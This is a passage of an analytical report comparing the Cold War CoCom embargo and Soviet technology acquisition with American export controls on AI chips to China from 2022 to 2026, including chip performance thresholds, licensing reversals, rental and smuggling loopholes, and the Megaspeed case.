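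In *Can Export Controls Win a New Cold War*, Marks traces how Washington then relaxed its export controls on China. Nixon began by treating China and the Soviet Union alike. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, Carter allowed China to buy non-lethal military equipment and took it out of the Soviet Union's category in the export rules. The Reagan administration let China buy technology at twice the level allowed to the Soviets before the invasion. In 1983 it moved China into the same category as Western Europe and Japan, though the most sensitive goods still needed individual approval.

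China was a one-party communist state throughout, but its relationship with Moscow had changed, and Washington wanted China as a counterweight to the Soviet Union. The Cold War embargo thus depended more on whose side a country was on than on how it was governed. West German officials feared in 1979 that favouring China would break CoCom apart, but the committee survived.

### Why the controls spread

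Lind and Mastanduno, professors of government at Dartmouth, argue that controls tend to grow even when governments intend them to be narrow. The early history of CoCom only partly supports this. According to an estimate reproduced by the Office of Technology Assessment, the embargo list grew from 86 items in November 1949 to 285 in January 1952, during the Korean War. It then shrank to 118 by July 1958, as tensions eased and the Europeans pressed for more trade, and had risen to 149 by 1976. These counts are crude, since one item might be a single machine and another a whole class of computers, but they suggest that the list grew in a crisis and shrank afterwards.

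The growth that Lind and Mastanduno describe came mostly in the late 1970s and the 1980s. It began in 1976, when a Pentagon task force under J. Fred Bucy, of the chipmaker Texas Instruments, advised the government to concentrate less on products and more on the know-how needed to design and manufacture them. Civilian and military electronics depend on much the same know-how, so a focus that could have narrowed the controls meant restricting far more. The Bucy Report even favoured controls on computers for ordinary commercial use, arguing that using them would give the Soviets the "cultural preparedness" to exploit advanced technology. The Defense Department then listed 15 broad areas of critical technology, including software, sensors and computer networking.

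America's partners objected that they had no legal power to control know-how, as opposed to equipment. The Pentagon later qualified Bucy's advice. By 1985 its analysts had found that most Soviet requests were for hardware, and concluded that protecting dual-use products was as important as protecting the knowledge behind them.

The invasion of Afghanistan added to the pressure, and Washington urged its partners to tighten their controls, including those on personal computers. Some of the invading troops used trucks from the Kama River plant, which had Western equipment that American officials had considered harmless. Members of Congress who distrusted détente publicised such cases, which made officials cautious. An official who approved a sale that later helped the Soviet army could face a scandal, while one who refused a harmless sale risked little. In the 1980s the Defense Department insisted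 on controlling personal computers that, as *The Economist* pointed out, anyone could buy in a thousand different places.

The allies resisted. According to the press report *Cocom Feuds Over Trade to East Bloc*, by July 1984 the United States had proposed controls on robotics, spacecraft and large floating dry docks, but had withdrawn many other proposals and given up trying to turn CoCom into a treaty organisation.

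### Controls as rewards and punishments

American law had allowed export controls for foreign policy as well as security reasons since 1949. Under Carter, officials at the National Security Council proposed "conditioned flexibility", which meant restricting or releasing goods according to how the Soviet Union behaved. These goods included oil-drilling equipment and common computers, which CoCom allowed. At other times the State Department wanted to relax controls to encourage Soviet agreement on arms control.

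In July 1978, amid anger over the trial of the dissident Anatoly Shcharansky, Carter refused to let the American firm Sperry-Univac sell a computer to TASS, the Soviet news agency. He reversed the decision the following April, but a French company eventually got the contract. After the invasion of Afghanistan, he suspended grain sales and shelved licences for dual-use goods. Reagan imposed sanctions on Poland and the Soviet Union after Poland declared martial law in 1981, and caused a crisis in NATO by applying them to European firms supplying a Soviet gas pipeline. Controls loosened again after Mikhail Gorbachev changed the direction of Soviet foreign policy, and in 1988 Congress limited them more closely to technology with military uses.

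These punishments did not quickly change Soviet conduct, and Soviet troops stayed in Afghanistan until 1989. American companies complained that "light switch" diplomacy made it hard to sign contracts, and the allies refused to let CoCom become a political instrument. Using export controls to influence Soviet conduct also conflicts with using them to keep dangerous technology out of Soviet hands. A government that offers to sell a technology in return for good behaviour admits that it could accept the sale, which makes it harder to persuade allies that the technology is too dangerous to export.

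### How the Soviets obtained Western technology

The CIA's *Soviet Acquisitions of Western Technology and Its National Security Implications* (1982) describes how a Soviet state committee spent scarce foreign currency on Western technology that was legally for sale, and turned to the intelligence services only when it could not get something openly.

Much of what the West learned about this system came from Vladimir Vetrov, whom French intelligence code-named Farewell. He worked in Moscow for Directorate T, the part of the KGB that collected science and technology. Oleson (2024), in *Farewell Dossier*, recounts that Vetrov's job was to evaluate what officers abroad sent home, which gave him an overview of the worldwide operation. In 1980 he offered to spy for France, and passed on secrets by swapping shopping baskets with the wife of a French military attaché. The National Academies' *Balancing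 the National Interest* confirms that his papers were an important source for the Department of Defense's *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology* (1985).

The main programme filled requests from weapons designers in 12 industries for particular documents or machines. The Military Industrial Commission ranked the requests, set a maximum price for each and assigned them to collectors, chiefly the KGB, the military intelligence service (GRU) and their East European counterparts. It set aside about half a billion roubles a year for this. The industries then reported their savings, estimating, for example, that documents on the American F-18 fighter had saved some five years of work on a new radar. About 90 per cent of the roughly 100,000 documents that the collectors acquired each year were unclassified, so most did not have to be stolen.

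A second programme bought equipment in bulk for Soviet factories, often illegally. It relied on private traders who falsified licences, invented customers and set up front companies. The Department of Defense knew of more than 300 firms in over 30 countries that took part. Richard Mueller, a West German, at one time had more than 75. In 1983 he tried to smuggle seven American VAX computers to the Soviet Union through South Africa, West Germany and Sweden, but Swedish and West German authorities seized much of the shipment. *Stolen U.S. Technology Boosts Soviet Strength, Report Says*, a 1982 news report, states that Soviet agents also set up a company in the United States that moved $10 million worth of chipmaking equipment. The Soviets acquired more than 2,500 major pieces of such equipment from the early 1970s to the early 1980s, some of it uncontrolled. They used Western hardware in production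 and also copied it, most famously IBM's computers.

### What the percentages measure

The best-known statistic about Soviet technology espionage comes from John McMahon, the CIA's deputy director. Lind and Mastanduno quote him as saying, at a 1982 meeting between industry and government, that 75 per cent of the militarily significant Western technology in Soviet hands had come through the intelligence services. That figure includes material that intelligence officers gathered openly, so it is not the share that the Soviets stole. Inman (1982), in *Scientific Communication and National Security*, gave the Senate a slightly lower figure in May of that year, as did McMahon in a 1984 talk whose transcript survives with Keatley (1984), *Letter to John McMahon from Anne Keatley*.

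| Figure | What it measures | Who produced it |
|---|---|---|
| 75 per cent | Militarily significant Western items that came through Soviet intelligence services, openly or secretly | McMahon, 1982 |
| About 70 per cent | Militarily useful acquisitions that came through Soviet and East European intelligence services, openly or secretly | Inman, 1982 |
| About 70 per cent | The most significant military-related items, counting only those that the KGB and GRU obtained | McMahon, 1984, in Keatley |
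| 60–70 per cent | Fully met requests in the main Soviet programme that Soviet and East European intelligence services fulfilled | Department of Defense, 1985 |
| About 70 per cent | Items from the West that were subject to export controls, whoever obtained them | Soviet officials, in the Farewell papers, according to the National Academies |

The Department of Defense found that the Soviets met only about a third of their requests in any one year. This is the most useful number for judging how often they got what they wanted, which the figures above don't measure. The department took it as strong evidence that export controls, counterintelligence and better security at companies were having an effect. That inference is reasonable, but some requests may have failed for other reasons, and the Soviets could try again the next year.

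The American officials who published these numbers wanted stricter controls. The Soviet records are also biased, because managers tended to exaggerate their savings to make themselves look important. The Department of Defense acknowledged this but still considered the estimates conservative.

### Did the embargo work?

Philip Hanson, who wrote a standard study of Soviet technology imports in 1981, concluded that the embargo was "probably" an important constraint on Soviet military capabilities, because it helped delay Soviet progress. His caution was justified, since estimates of the delay vary widely and do not all measure the same thing.

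In 1978 Maurice Mountain, who had directed the Pentagon's export controls, estimated that restrictions on electronics had contributed to an American lead of about two to five years. The Department of Defense later put the Western lead in microelectronics at 10 to 12 years in the mid-1970s and four to six years by 1985. In 1986 the CIA estimated that the Soviet semiconductor industry was eight to nine years behind. The estimates may differ partly because they compare different things, since a country can make a few good chips in a laboratory years before its factories can mass-produce them. But they are too far apart for anyone to say with confidence how many years the embargo gained.

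In explaining the shrinking lead, the Pentagon attributed most Soviet progress to Western production equipment, much of which the Soviets had bought illegally. If that is right, CoCom failed to protect one of the most important technologies on its list, but an embargo that had kept the equipment from the Soviets would have held them back.

Merton, in *Cold War Insights for Evidence-Driven Tech Competition Today*, reports that a 1986 CIA study considered export controls only "possibly" a cause of the semiconductor gap and put more of the blame on Soviet production and management. Technology that the Soviets could buy legally offers one test of whether access was the problem. Xerox sold them 4,000 photocopiers, yet a 1975 survey found that 85 per cent of Soviet design offices still copied drawings by hand. Hanson found that imported chemical plants left the industry dependent on foreign suppliers.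 The managers of one plant had British exporters rewrite an instruction to open a valve to specify using both hands and turning it three times anticlockwise.

The planning system explains much of this. Factory managers had quotas to meet, and installing new equipment could disrupt production for months. Few would lose business to competitors if they fell behind. Even scarce imports did not reliably reach the people who could use them best. According to Galeev and Sastry, a truck factory, military plants, the state tourist agency and the Soviet Olympic Committee all sought the same IBM computer. Soviet industry would therefore have lagged in many fields even without the embargo.

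The Soviet armed forces, however, had first claim on money, equipment and the best engineers. McMahon insisted in 1984 that they had disproved the old belief that the Soviets could not use stolen technology. He had an interest in saying so, but the two views are compatible, because an embargo could have delayed particular weapons while making little difference to the economy as a whole. That would fit Hanson's conclusion, which was about military capabilities.

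The effects of denying goods to the Soviets are clearer in a smaller embargo. In 1962 the United States tried to stop its allies from selling the Soviets large steel pipe for an oil pipeline to Eastern Europe. West Germany complied, but Britain, Italy and Japan did not. The pipeline was finished about a year late, and the Soviets expanded their own pipe industry in response to the embargo.

Others rate CoCom's success much more highly. Marks writes that it is not much of an exaggeration to say that export controls, along with NATO, played the key role in the West's victory. He notes that visitors to Russia after 1989 found a society that resembled the America of the early 1950s. That doesn't show that export controls caused the lag, and Marks adds that the communist countries had largely cut themselves off from Western trade. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, argued soon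 after the Cold War that American superiority in military technology had done perhaps more than anything else to defeat the Soviet Union. Even if that is right, the superiority could have come mainly from American innovation rather than export controls.

Galeev and Sastry say that CoCom "worked" for all practical purposes, but they describe weak enforcement and mixed results. Merton thinks the best indirect evidence for the controls is how hard Moscow lobbied against them. The lobbying suggests that the controls hurt the Soviets, but it doesn't show that they changed the outcome of the Cold War.

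### Lind and Mastanduno's case for pessimism

Lind and Mastanduno accept that the controls plausibly helped the West keep its lead. But the Soviet Union still remained a dangerous military rival for four decades, they note, and they expect controls on China to achieve less. They argue that as controls spread, officials have more licences to check, allies have more reason to defect, and the rival learns to get round the restrictions. They add that when the United States tries to force its partners into line by applying American rules to foreign companies, it damages the alliances on which the controls depend.

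CoCom ran into all these problems under favourable conditions. Its members belonged to military alliances against the Soviet Union and did at most 10 per cent of their trade with the Warsaw Pact. They had a standing committee whose decisions applied to everyone at once. Even so, companies in Japan and Norway sold the Soviet Union machines that helped make its submarines quieter. Today's suppliers of chip technology trade heavily with China, disagree about how threatening it is, and have no equivalent committee. Lind and Mastanduno advise against creating a new CoCom because it would force countries such as South Korea to choose a side, and some might refuse.

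They see absorption, the ability to use acquired technology and improve on it, as another reason for pessimism. The Soviets obtained a great deal of technology and used it badly, whereas Chinese companies learn quickly from what they get. This is their most important point about China, but it also supports a different conclusion. A country that uses technology well benefits more from each machine it obtains, so it also loses more when it is denied one. Until Chinese firms can make substitutes, controls on China could therefore do more damage than CoCom did, provided that they keep the technology out, which the Soviet record gives good reason to doubt.

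### From CoCom to Wassenaar

CoCom's members dissolved it in 1994, three years after the Soviet Union collapsed. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, began in 1996. It has a common control list of conventional weapons and dual-use technology but does not name target countries. Members tell one another about their exports, but each government decides for itself what to sell, whereas CoCom's members could veto one another's sales.

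Russia has belonged to the Wassenaar Arrangement since the beginning, along with other countries from the former Soviet bloc. This made sense when governments were mainly worried about states such as Iran and North Korea. But as relations between Russia and the West have worsened, Russia has obstructed updates to the control list and used the exchange of information to gather intelligence, according to Lind and Mastanduno. China is not a member. The most advanced chipmaking machines are on the control list, but this does not require members to withhold them from China, and the United States has built its controls on China outside the arrangement.

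## American controls on AI chips for China since 2022

Since October 2022 the United States has required a licence to sell China the chips that train the largest AI models. Officials have extended the controls almost every year, but since July 2025 they have also agreed to allow sales of chips they had earlier withheld, partly in exchange for concessions on trade. By late 2026 Washington had approved the sale of more than 879,000 powerful chips to Chinese companies, but few seem to have arrived. By then, a new rule also restricted which chips the same companies could rent abroad.

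### The 2022 rule and the chips Nvidia designed around it

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the US Commerce Department, issued its first rule on AI chips in 2022. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* covered advanced chips, computers containing them and some of the equipment used to make the chips. BIS would review most license applications under a presumption of denial, meaning it would refuse them unless the applicant had an unusually good case. It also restricted Americans from supporting work at certain Chinese chip plants, starting five days after it announced the rule.

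A chip needed a licence only if it met thresholds for both computing performance and the speed at which it exchanged data with other chips. The law firm Arent Fox's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022) highlighted the second threshold, 600 gigabytes a second or more, for exporters. Developers train a large model on thousands of chips at once, so slow connections between the chips can waste much of their computing power.

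The rule measures a chip's arithmetic by total processing performance, or TPP. This is the number of operations the chip can do each second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Chips do more operations a second on shorter numbers, and multiplying by the length puts these different speeds on one scale. Nvidia's A100, for example, does 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers and 624 trillion on 8-bit numbers. Its TPP is 4,992 either way (312 × 16, or 624 × 8), just over the limit of 4,800. The rule uses the highest product a chip reaches at any bit length. It does not count the doubled speeds that makers advertise for "sparse" data, in which many of the numbers are zero.

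| Nvidia chip | Trillion 16-bit operations per second | TPP | Multiple of the 4,800 limit | Memory bandwidth (gigabytes per second) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 4,992 | 1.04 | about 2,000 |
| H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 0.49 | 4,000 |
| H200 | 989.5 | 15,832 | 3.3 | 4,800 |
| B200 (Blackwell) | 2,250 | 36,000 | 7.5 | about 8,000 |

Nvidia kept its Chinese customers by designing chips that exchanged data too slowly to fall under the controls. The A800 did the same arithmetic as the A100 but exchanged data at only 400 gigabytes a second. Nvidia then slowed the connections on its next chip, the H100, and sold that version in China as the H800. The H800's total processing performance (TPP) was about 15,800, more than three times the A100's, and Chinese companies could legally buy it for much of 2023.

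BIS closed this gap in October 2023 by dropping the data-transfer test, so a TPP of 4,800 alone was enough to restrict a chip. It also began to measure performance density, TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, to stop companies from assembling the same power from many small, dense chips. A lower band, starting at a TPP of 2,400 for most designs, covered chips just below the main limit. Exporters had to notify BIS before selling these, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*.

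Nvidia responded with the H20, which had a TPP of 2,368. Dense chips fell into the lower band from a TPP of 1,600, but the H20's density was about 2.9 (2,368 divided by 814), below the required 3.2. Nvidia had plainly designed it to fit the rule. But the H20 also had twice the A100's memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip can fetch stored data. When a finished model answers users' questions, the chip often spends more time waiting for data than calculating. The H20 was therefore poor for training models but good for running them, a difference that TPP does not capture.

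In October 2023, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), a rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), extended licence requirements to dozens of other countries from which chips might reach China, though BIS expected to approve most sales to them. The rule also required a licence for sales to any company headquartered in China, wherever the buyer's data centre was. BIS wanted to stop Chinese firms from setting up servers abroad to train their models.

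Exporters complained that few people could understand the rules and that foreign suppliers, some of them Chinese, would replace them. BIS denied that the rules were so complex but said it shared the concern about the United States acting alone. It defended giving no warning in 2022 by arguing that a six-month delay would have let Chinese buyers stockpile parts and equipment.

### Memory chips and a worldwide licence

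In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) added high-bandwidth memory to the controls. This memory consists of stacked chips mounted beside an AI processor to feed it data. Two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, make most of the world's supply. Washington claimed authority over these foreign companies' sales because their factories use American technology, a form of extraterritorial control. The rule mainly hurt Chinese companies designing their own AI chips. It did not cover memory already packaged with a permitted processor, so China could still get it inside the H20.

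A month later, in its last days, the Biden administration proposed requiring licences to export AI chips almost anywhere. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI Diffusion rule, also controlled the trained parameters of the most advanced closed models. It exempted the United States and 18 allies and partners from most of its limits, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* explains. Most other countries would have had a quota of 790 million TPP through 2027, or about 50,000 chips as powerful as the H200, though trusted data-centre operators could have obtained more. Countries under American arms embargoes, including China, would have been allowed none.

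The rule would have been the closest thing yet to a map of American and non-American AI blocs, but companies never had to comply with most of it. Industry and several partner governments protested, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and promised a replacement. AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026) reported that by July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who oversees BIS, was telling Congress that he didn't think the rule was worth replacing.

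### Chips as a bargaining counter

In April 2025 the administration told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell the H20 to China, which stopped the sales. In July it said it would grant the licences. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, linked the reversal to negotiations over rare earths, metals that American manufacturers need and that China mostly supplies. In August Nvidia and its competitor AMD agreed to pay the US government 15 per cent of their revenue from AI chip sales to China.

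China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia that summer over alleged security risks in the H20, which Nvidia denied, and officials steered companies towards Chinese chips. The Chinese government has therefore also restrained sales since at least 2025.

In September 2025 BIS issued the Affiliates Rule, which extended restrictions on blacklisted companies to firms they owned at least half of. China responded in October with sweeping controls on rare earths. After Trump and President Xi Jinping met in South Korea, each side suspended its measure. Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues One-Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion* (2025) says the United States suspended its rule in exchange for the Chinese suspension. The American suspension runs for a year from 10 November 2025 (Federal Register, 2025).

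Washington also held back on new restrictions. Reuters, citing two people familiar with the matter, reported that the Commerce Department had put off blacklisting more than 100 companies flagged as security risks, including DeepSeek and the memory maker ChangXin, to avoid raising tensions with Beijing. The department had added no Chinese company to the list since October 2025, the longest such period in more than a decade according to Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee. Meeks accused Trump of turning export controls into "a bargaining chip". Kessler replied that enforcing the existing list was important.

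### Opening the door to the H200

In December 2025 Trump said he would let Nvidia sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, with the US government taking 25 per cent. BIS set out the terms in January in *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). It replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 is well within these limits, and AMD's MI325X, at about 20,900 TPP, is only just within them. Nvidia's Blackwell chips remain well over the limits.

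The conditions protect American customers first. Exporters must certify that sales to China will not delay any American order or take up factory capacity that American buyers need. A company's shipments of each chip to China may not exceed half of what it has shipped of that chip to users in the United States. This cap applies to each chip separately, so it does not limit the total China may buy across different chips.

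The buyer must also screen its own customers, secure the building where the chips are kept and disclose remote users from China and several other countries. The chips may not go to prohibited military users. Before they leave the United States, an independent American laboratory must test a sample from each batch to confirm that the chips are no more powerful than the licence allows. Once the chips have been shipped, BIS has to rely largely on the buyer's procedures to find out what happens to them.

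The change applied only to exports from the United States to users in China. BIS kept the presumption of denial for Chinese companies' data centres in other countries. Alibaba could therefore hope for a licence to install H200s in Hangzhou but not in Singapore, where American officials could inspect them more easily. This makes little sense as a limit on Chinese companies' computing power, although the testing and the government's 25 per cent both depend on routing chips through the United States.

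There was a reasonable argument for selling the H200. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive at the time, argued that American companies competing abroad would hold back their Chinese rivals, and BIS could point out that the H200 was no longer Nvidia's best chip. By TPP, it is less than half as powerful as a B200. It is also no more powerful by that measure than the H800, which Nvidia sold in China until the 2023 rule, though it has larger, faster memory and better connections to other chips. But it is 6.7 times as powerful as the H20, whose sale the same administration had stopped nine months earlier.

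### Approved but not shipped

In November 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee released normally confidential licensing records. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026), BIS had approved more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips between December 2025 and May 2026, out of 3.4 million that companies had applied to sell. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and Tencent each had approval for 150,000, counting subsidiaries, and Alibaba had approval for 75,000. The committee noted that Alibaba and Tencent were on the Department of War's list of Chinese military companies.

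If all 879,000 chips were H200s, their combined TPP would be about 13.9 billion. China would need about 5.9 million H20s to match that. The approvals therefore allowed a very large increase in computing power, but the records, dated 11 May 2026, list the transactions as "Approved, not shipped".

Deliveries of H200s had begun by July, but Kessler told the committee that there had been only "minimal exports". *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026) quotes him calling the quantity trivial. EconoTimes, citing Reuters, reports that Nvidia later said it had stopped shipping H200s to China even though it held some licences. It is unclear from the records whether any of the approved chips reached China by another route after May.

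Washington's conditions explain some of the delay, but Beijing's resistance probably explains why companies with licences bought so little. Reuters reported in January 2026 that Chinese customs officials had told agents not to let H200s in, and China's government had already discouraged purchases of the weaker H20. It has obvious reasons to do so, since American chips take sales from Huawei and other domestic makers, and Washington has shown that it can cut off the supply. The gap between 879,000 approvals and very few deliveries is therefore poor evidence that American controls are working.

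### Renting chips in other countries

A Chinese company that cannot buy a chip may still be able to use it over the internet by renting computing time from someone who has bought the chip and installed it in another country, such as Malaysia. TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* describes how firms built data centres across Southeast Asia and sold the capacity to Chinese technology companies. The 2023 rule covered overseas data centres that Chinese companies owned, but much of this business involved owners from other countries.

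The withdrawal of the AI Diffusion rule added to the confusion, because the rule had absorbed the 2023 licence requirement for Chinese companies abroad. When BIS stopped enforcing the rule, exporters asked whether the older requirement still applied to the most advanced chips. BIS did not answer until a year later, when *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), dated 31 May, stated that the requirement did apply and always had. But BIS also told legitimate data-centre operators that they did not need to stop using chips they already had. At the July hearing, Bill Huizenga, a Republican, objected that Chinese companies could apparently keep Blackwell chips they had acquired through loopholes or smuggling. Kessler said that companies without licences should report themselves.

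BIS finally restricted renting in an interim final rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes the rule in detail. A company now needs a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the centre will provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China or in other countries under American arms embargoes. The limit is 12 million TPP in total, equivalent to about 760 H200s or 330 B200s. Data centres that share work over a network count as one. Chinese customers might still stay under the limit by using many unconnected sites, which would work for answering users' questions but would work badly for training a single large model.

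The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for many American-owned buyers. It formally repeals most of the AI Diffusion rule. Data centres already serving Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days to obtain a licence. EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) reports that BIS cited an "unacceptable risk of diversion" from the five countries and left open the possibility of exempting commercial recommendation systems, such as those that choose which videos a user sees. Beijing called the controls "economic coercion".

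When BIS announced the rule, it said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it. Chris McGuire, a former State Department official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, took this to mean that "Commerce resisted publishing this rule to the bitter end", TechSpot reports. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had already accused the Commerce Department of standing in the way. Commerce, which is responsible for enforcing the controls, thus appears to have been less keen on them than the Treasury, which handles trade talks with China.

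### How many chips are smuggled?

Smuggling, unlike renting, brings restricted chips into China illegally, and nobody has a reliable total. Researchers at the think tank CNAS estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with 140,000 as their middle estimate. The range is wide because they relied mostly on press reports and other indirect evidence. In 2025 the *Financial Times* examined sales contracts and company filings, interviewed people in the trade, and concluded that at least $1 billion worth of Nvidia's restricted chips had reached China in the three months after the H20 stop. That figure rests on firmer evidence, but it is a minimum for one unusual period, so multiplying it by four would not give a sound annual estimate.

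Prosecutions give another minimum estimate of chip smuggling. The US Department of Justice's *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice* (2026) counted 17 defendants in six investigations since Trump returned to office, over alleged smuggling of "billions of dollars' worth of semiconductors". Courts may not uphold all of these charges. The number of prosecutions also depends on how hard investigators look, so a rise could mean more smuggling or better enforcement.

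Chip smugglers use much the same methods as the Soviet Union's illegal suppliers did. But a given rate of leakage may matter more today, because a few thousand modern chips can train a strong AI model that millions of people then use, while a smuggled VAX computer in the 1980s could serve one Soviet plant.

### The Megaspeed case

Megaspeed, a cloud-computing company in Singapore, is the most prominent case of suspected diversion. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) cites reports that Megaspeed's former chief executive, Alice Huang, helped broker $12 billion in chip deals with Nvidia, and that some of the chips may have gone to China. Neither American nor Singaporean authorities have publicly established that any did.

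The American government has confirmed less. The Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024 into possible export violations. It asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025, and Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June. That month, American agents and Singaporean officers also inspected Megaspeed's premises and interviewed Huang. The US Department of Justice then took over the criminal side of the investigation. In its statement, it announced no charges against Megaspeed and referred only to "any criminal conduct that may have occurred".

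Singapore's police investigated suspected false declarations about server purchases and found insufficient evidence that Huang had committed an offence. But they warned her for knowingly giving inaccurate information that played down her role in Megaspeed, and Singapore has barred her from returning. Investigations of the company and six other people continue, according to The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026). Megaspeed says that its business is lawful and that Huang left in August 2025.

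Several news organisations have also reported that officials suspected Huang of spying for Beijing, but this allegation is much less well supported. Reuters, whose report The Straits Times carried, could not verify it. Two of its sources said that the evidence so far pointed to someone who shared information with Chinese intelligence, rather than a trained spy, and that American agencies were still trying to establish what the relationship was. Beijing denies that she is a spy.

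Even if every chip stayed in Southeast Asia, Chinese companies could have used them there. It is disputed whether that broke the rules at the time. In November, BIS made several assertions about the legal status of earlier data centres that served Chinese customers, but Morrison Foerster calls those assertions contestable. Megaspeed might therefore have smuggled chips, rented them out unlawfully, or run a legal business that the US government later decided to stop. It is also unclear whether officials mishandled the case, and House Democrats have asked for records on this.

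### Compared with the Soviet embargo

The most important difference from CoCom is that Washington can decide alone. CoCom needed agreement from more than a dozen governments, several of which had companies that could supply the same goods. Nvidia and AMD are both American, and Washington applies its rules to the chips TSMC makes for them in Taiwan, so it has been able to act quickly. Having a single seller makes the controls harder to evade but also easier to reverse. Any CoCom member could have blocked an American sale to the Soviet Union, but no ally had a chance to object to H200 sales to China. Washington also acted on its own authority when it loosened chip controls on the United Arab Emirates in July 2026 and tightened them on Malaysia in November.

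This advantage is much greater for finished AI chips than for what China needs to make its own. High-bandwidth memory comes mainly from South Korea and the best chipmaking machines from the Netherlands, so Washington has to persuade its allies to restrict exports, much as it did in CoCom's time.

CoCom also let many restricted goods through, but the present approvals are much larger. Assuming a price of $25,000 each, 879,000 chips would cost about $22 billion. All the sales that CoCom approved as exceptions in 1977 came to $214 million, or a little over $1 billion in today's money, and they were spread over many technologies. With the H200, Washington has approved large sales of the product that its policy is meant to withhold. Almost no chips have been delivered, so the departure from Cold War practice is smaller than the approvals suggest, but Washington probably did not cause the lack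 of deliveries.

Carter and Reagan also used technology as a reward or punishment, but usually to change Soviet political conduct. The Trump administration has bargained mainly for rare earths and revenue, and China has been able to bargain back because American factories depend on Chinese supplies. The Soviet Union had nothing comparable to withhold from the United States.

Bargaining over the controls makes the security argument for them harder to believe, as it did during the Cold War. American officials are asking Malaysia and Singapore to accept new licences because Chinese access to advanced chips could help China's armed forces. Yet they have approved hundreds of thousands of chips for Chinese companies, including some on the Department of War's list of Chinese military companies. The officials can correctly reply that a licensed H200 is less dangerous than an unlicensed Blackwell.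 But the governments burdened by these rules may reasonably wonder whether Washington will trade the controls away at the next summit.

### Do the controls work?

The best evidence that the controls work is China's shortage of computing power. By Kahl's figures, American companies have about seven times the capacity of Chinese ones. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that the ban on advanced chips was a bigger problem for his company than money. The applications for 3.4 million chips also suggest a shortage, though exporters may have asked for more than they expected to get. So does the rental of distant data centres, which companies would have less reason to pay for if they could get good chips at home.

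China could not easily make up the difference itself. Kessler told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could produce no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. If each matched Huawei's leading chip at the time, with a TPP of roughly 12,500, they would total 2.5 billion TPP. That is less than a fifth of what the 879,000 approved American chips would supply. Kessler was defending the controls, and some outside estimates of Huawei's output were much higher. But even three times as many Huawei chips would supply well under the total from the approved American chips.

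A company short of chips has to choose between training new models, trying out research ideas and serving its customers. On this view, the controls work if they reduce how many good models China builds, how widely it runs them and how quickly it improves them, even if they don't stop it from building good models.

Opponents of the controls can point to how little China trails the United States four years after the first rule. EconoTimes reports that senators who want stricter controls cite estimates of six to nine months. Chinese developers have got round the limits by buying chips designed to comply with the rules, renting others, smuggling some and using the chips they had more efficiently. Every restriction also gives Chinese buyers a reason to support domestic chipmakers. The companies that wrote to BIS in 2022 predicted this, and Beijing's lack of enthusiasm for the H200 suggests it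 is willing to accept worse chips now to depend less on the United States later.

Some of China's shortage would exist without the controls, because American companies spend far more on data centres than Chinese ones do. The small gap between the two countries' best models does not show that the controls have failed, since following a leader is easier than leading and China might have drawn level with unlimited chips. The controls have probably reduced how much AI China can run more than they have reduced the quality of its best models. That could be considered a success if the aim is to limit China's military and economic use of AI, but not if it is to keep China from building models near the frontier.

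Neither side's view has had a fair test, because Chinese companies have almost always been able to buy some useful American chip legally. They could buy the H800 until late 2023 and the H20 until April 2025, and Washington allowed sales again within months. Deliveries of the approved H200s would provide better evidence. If Chinese laboratories caught up soon after receiving them, a lack of chips had probably held them back. If the gap stayed the same, the controls had been hindering China less than their supporters believed.

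## Copying a rival's technology: Soviet computers and Chinese AI

In the late 1960s the Soviet Union decided to copy IBM's main family of computers, and by the mid-1970s its machines were about seven years behind Western ones. Chinese AI developers also learn from American products, but their best models trail American ones by months. AI models are easier to copy than computers were, and Chinese companies are much better at using what they obtain than Soviet factories were. China's position in chips, however, looks more like the Soviet one.

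### Why Moscow chose IBM

In the mid-1960s Soviet factories made many types of computer that could not run one another's programs. Customers had to write much of their own software, and often could not share it even with owners of the same model. Computers were also scarce. The CIA's *Soviet RYAD Computer Program* (1973) counted about 8,500 digital computers in use in the Soviet Union, compared with more than 100,000 in the United States.

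IBM's System/360, announced in 1964, was a family of computers of different sizes that could run the same programs. If Soviet machines could run these programs too, users would gain a large library of software, and designers would avoid much expensive development. The Soviet Union could also fill gaps in its own production with IBM machines and accessories.

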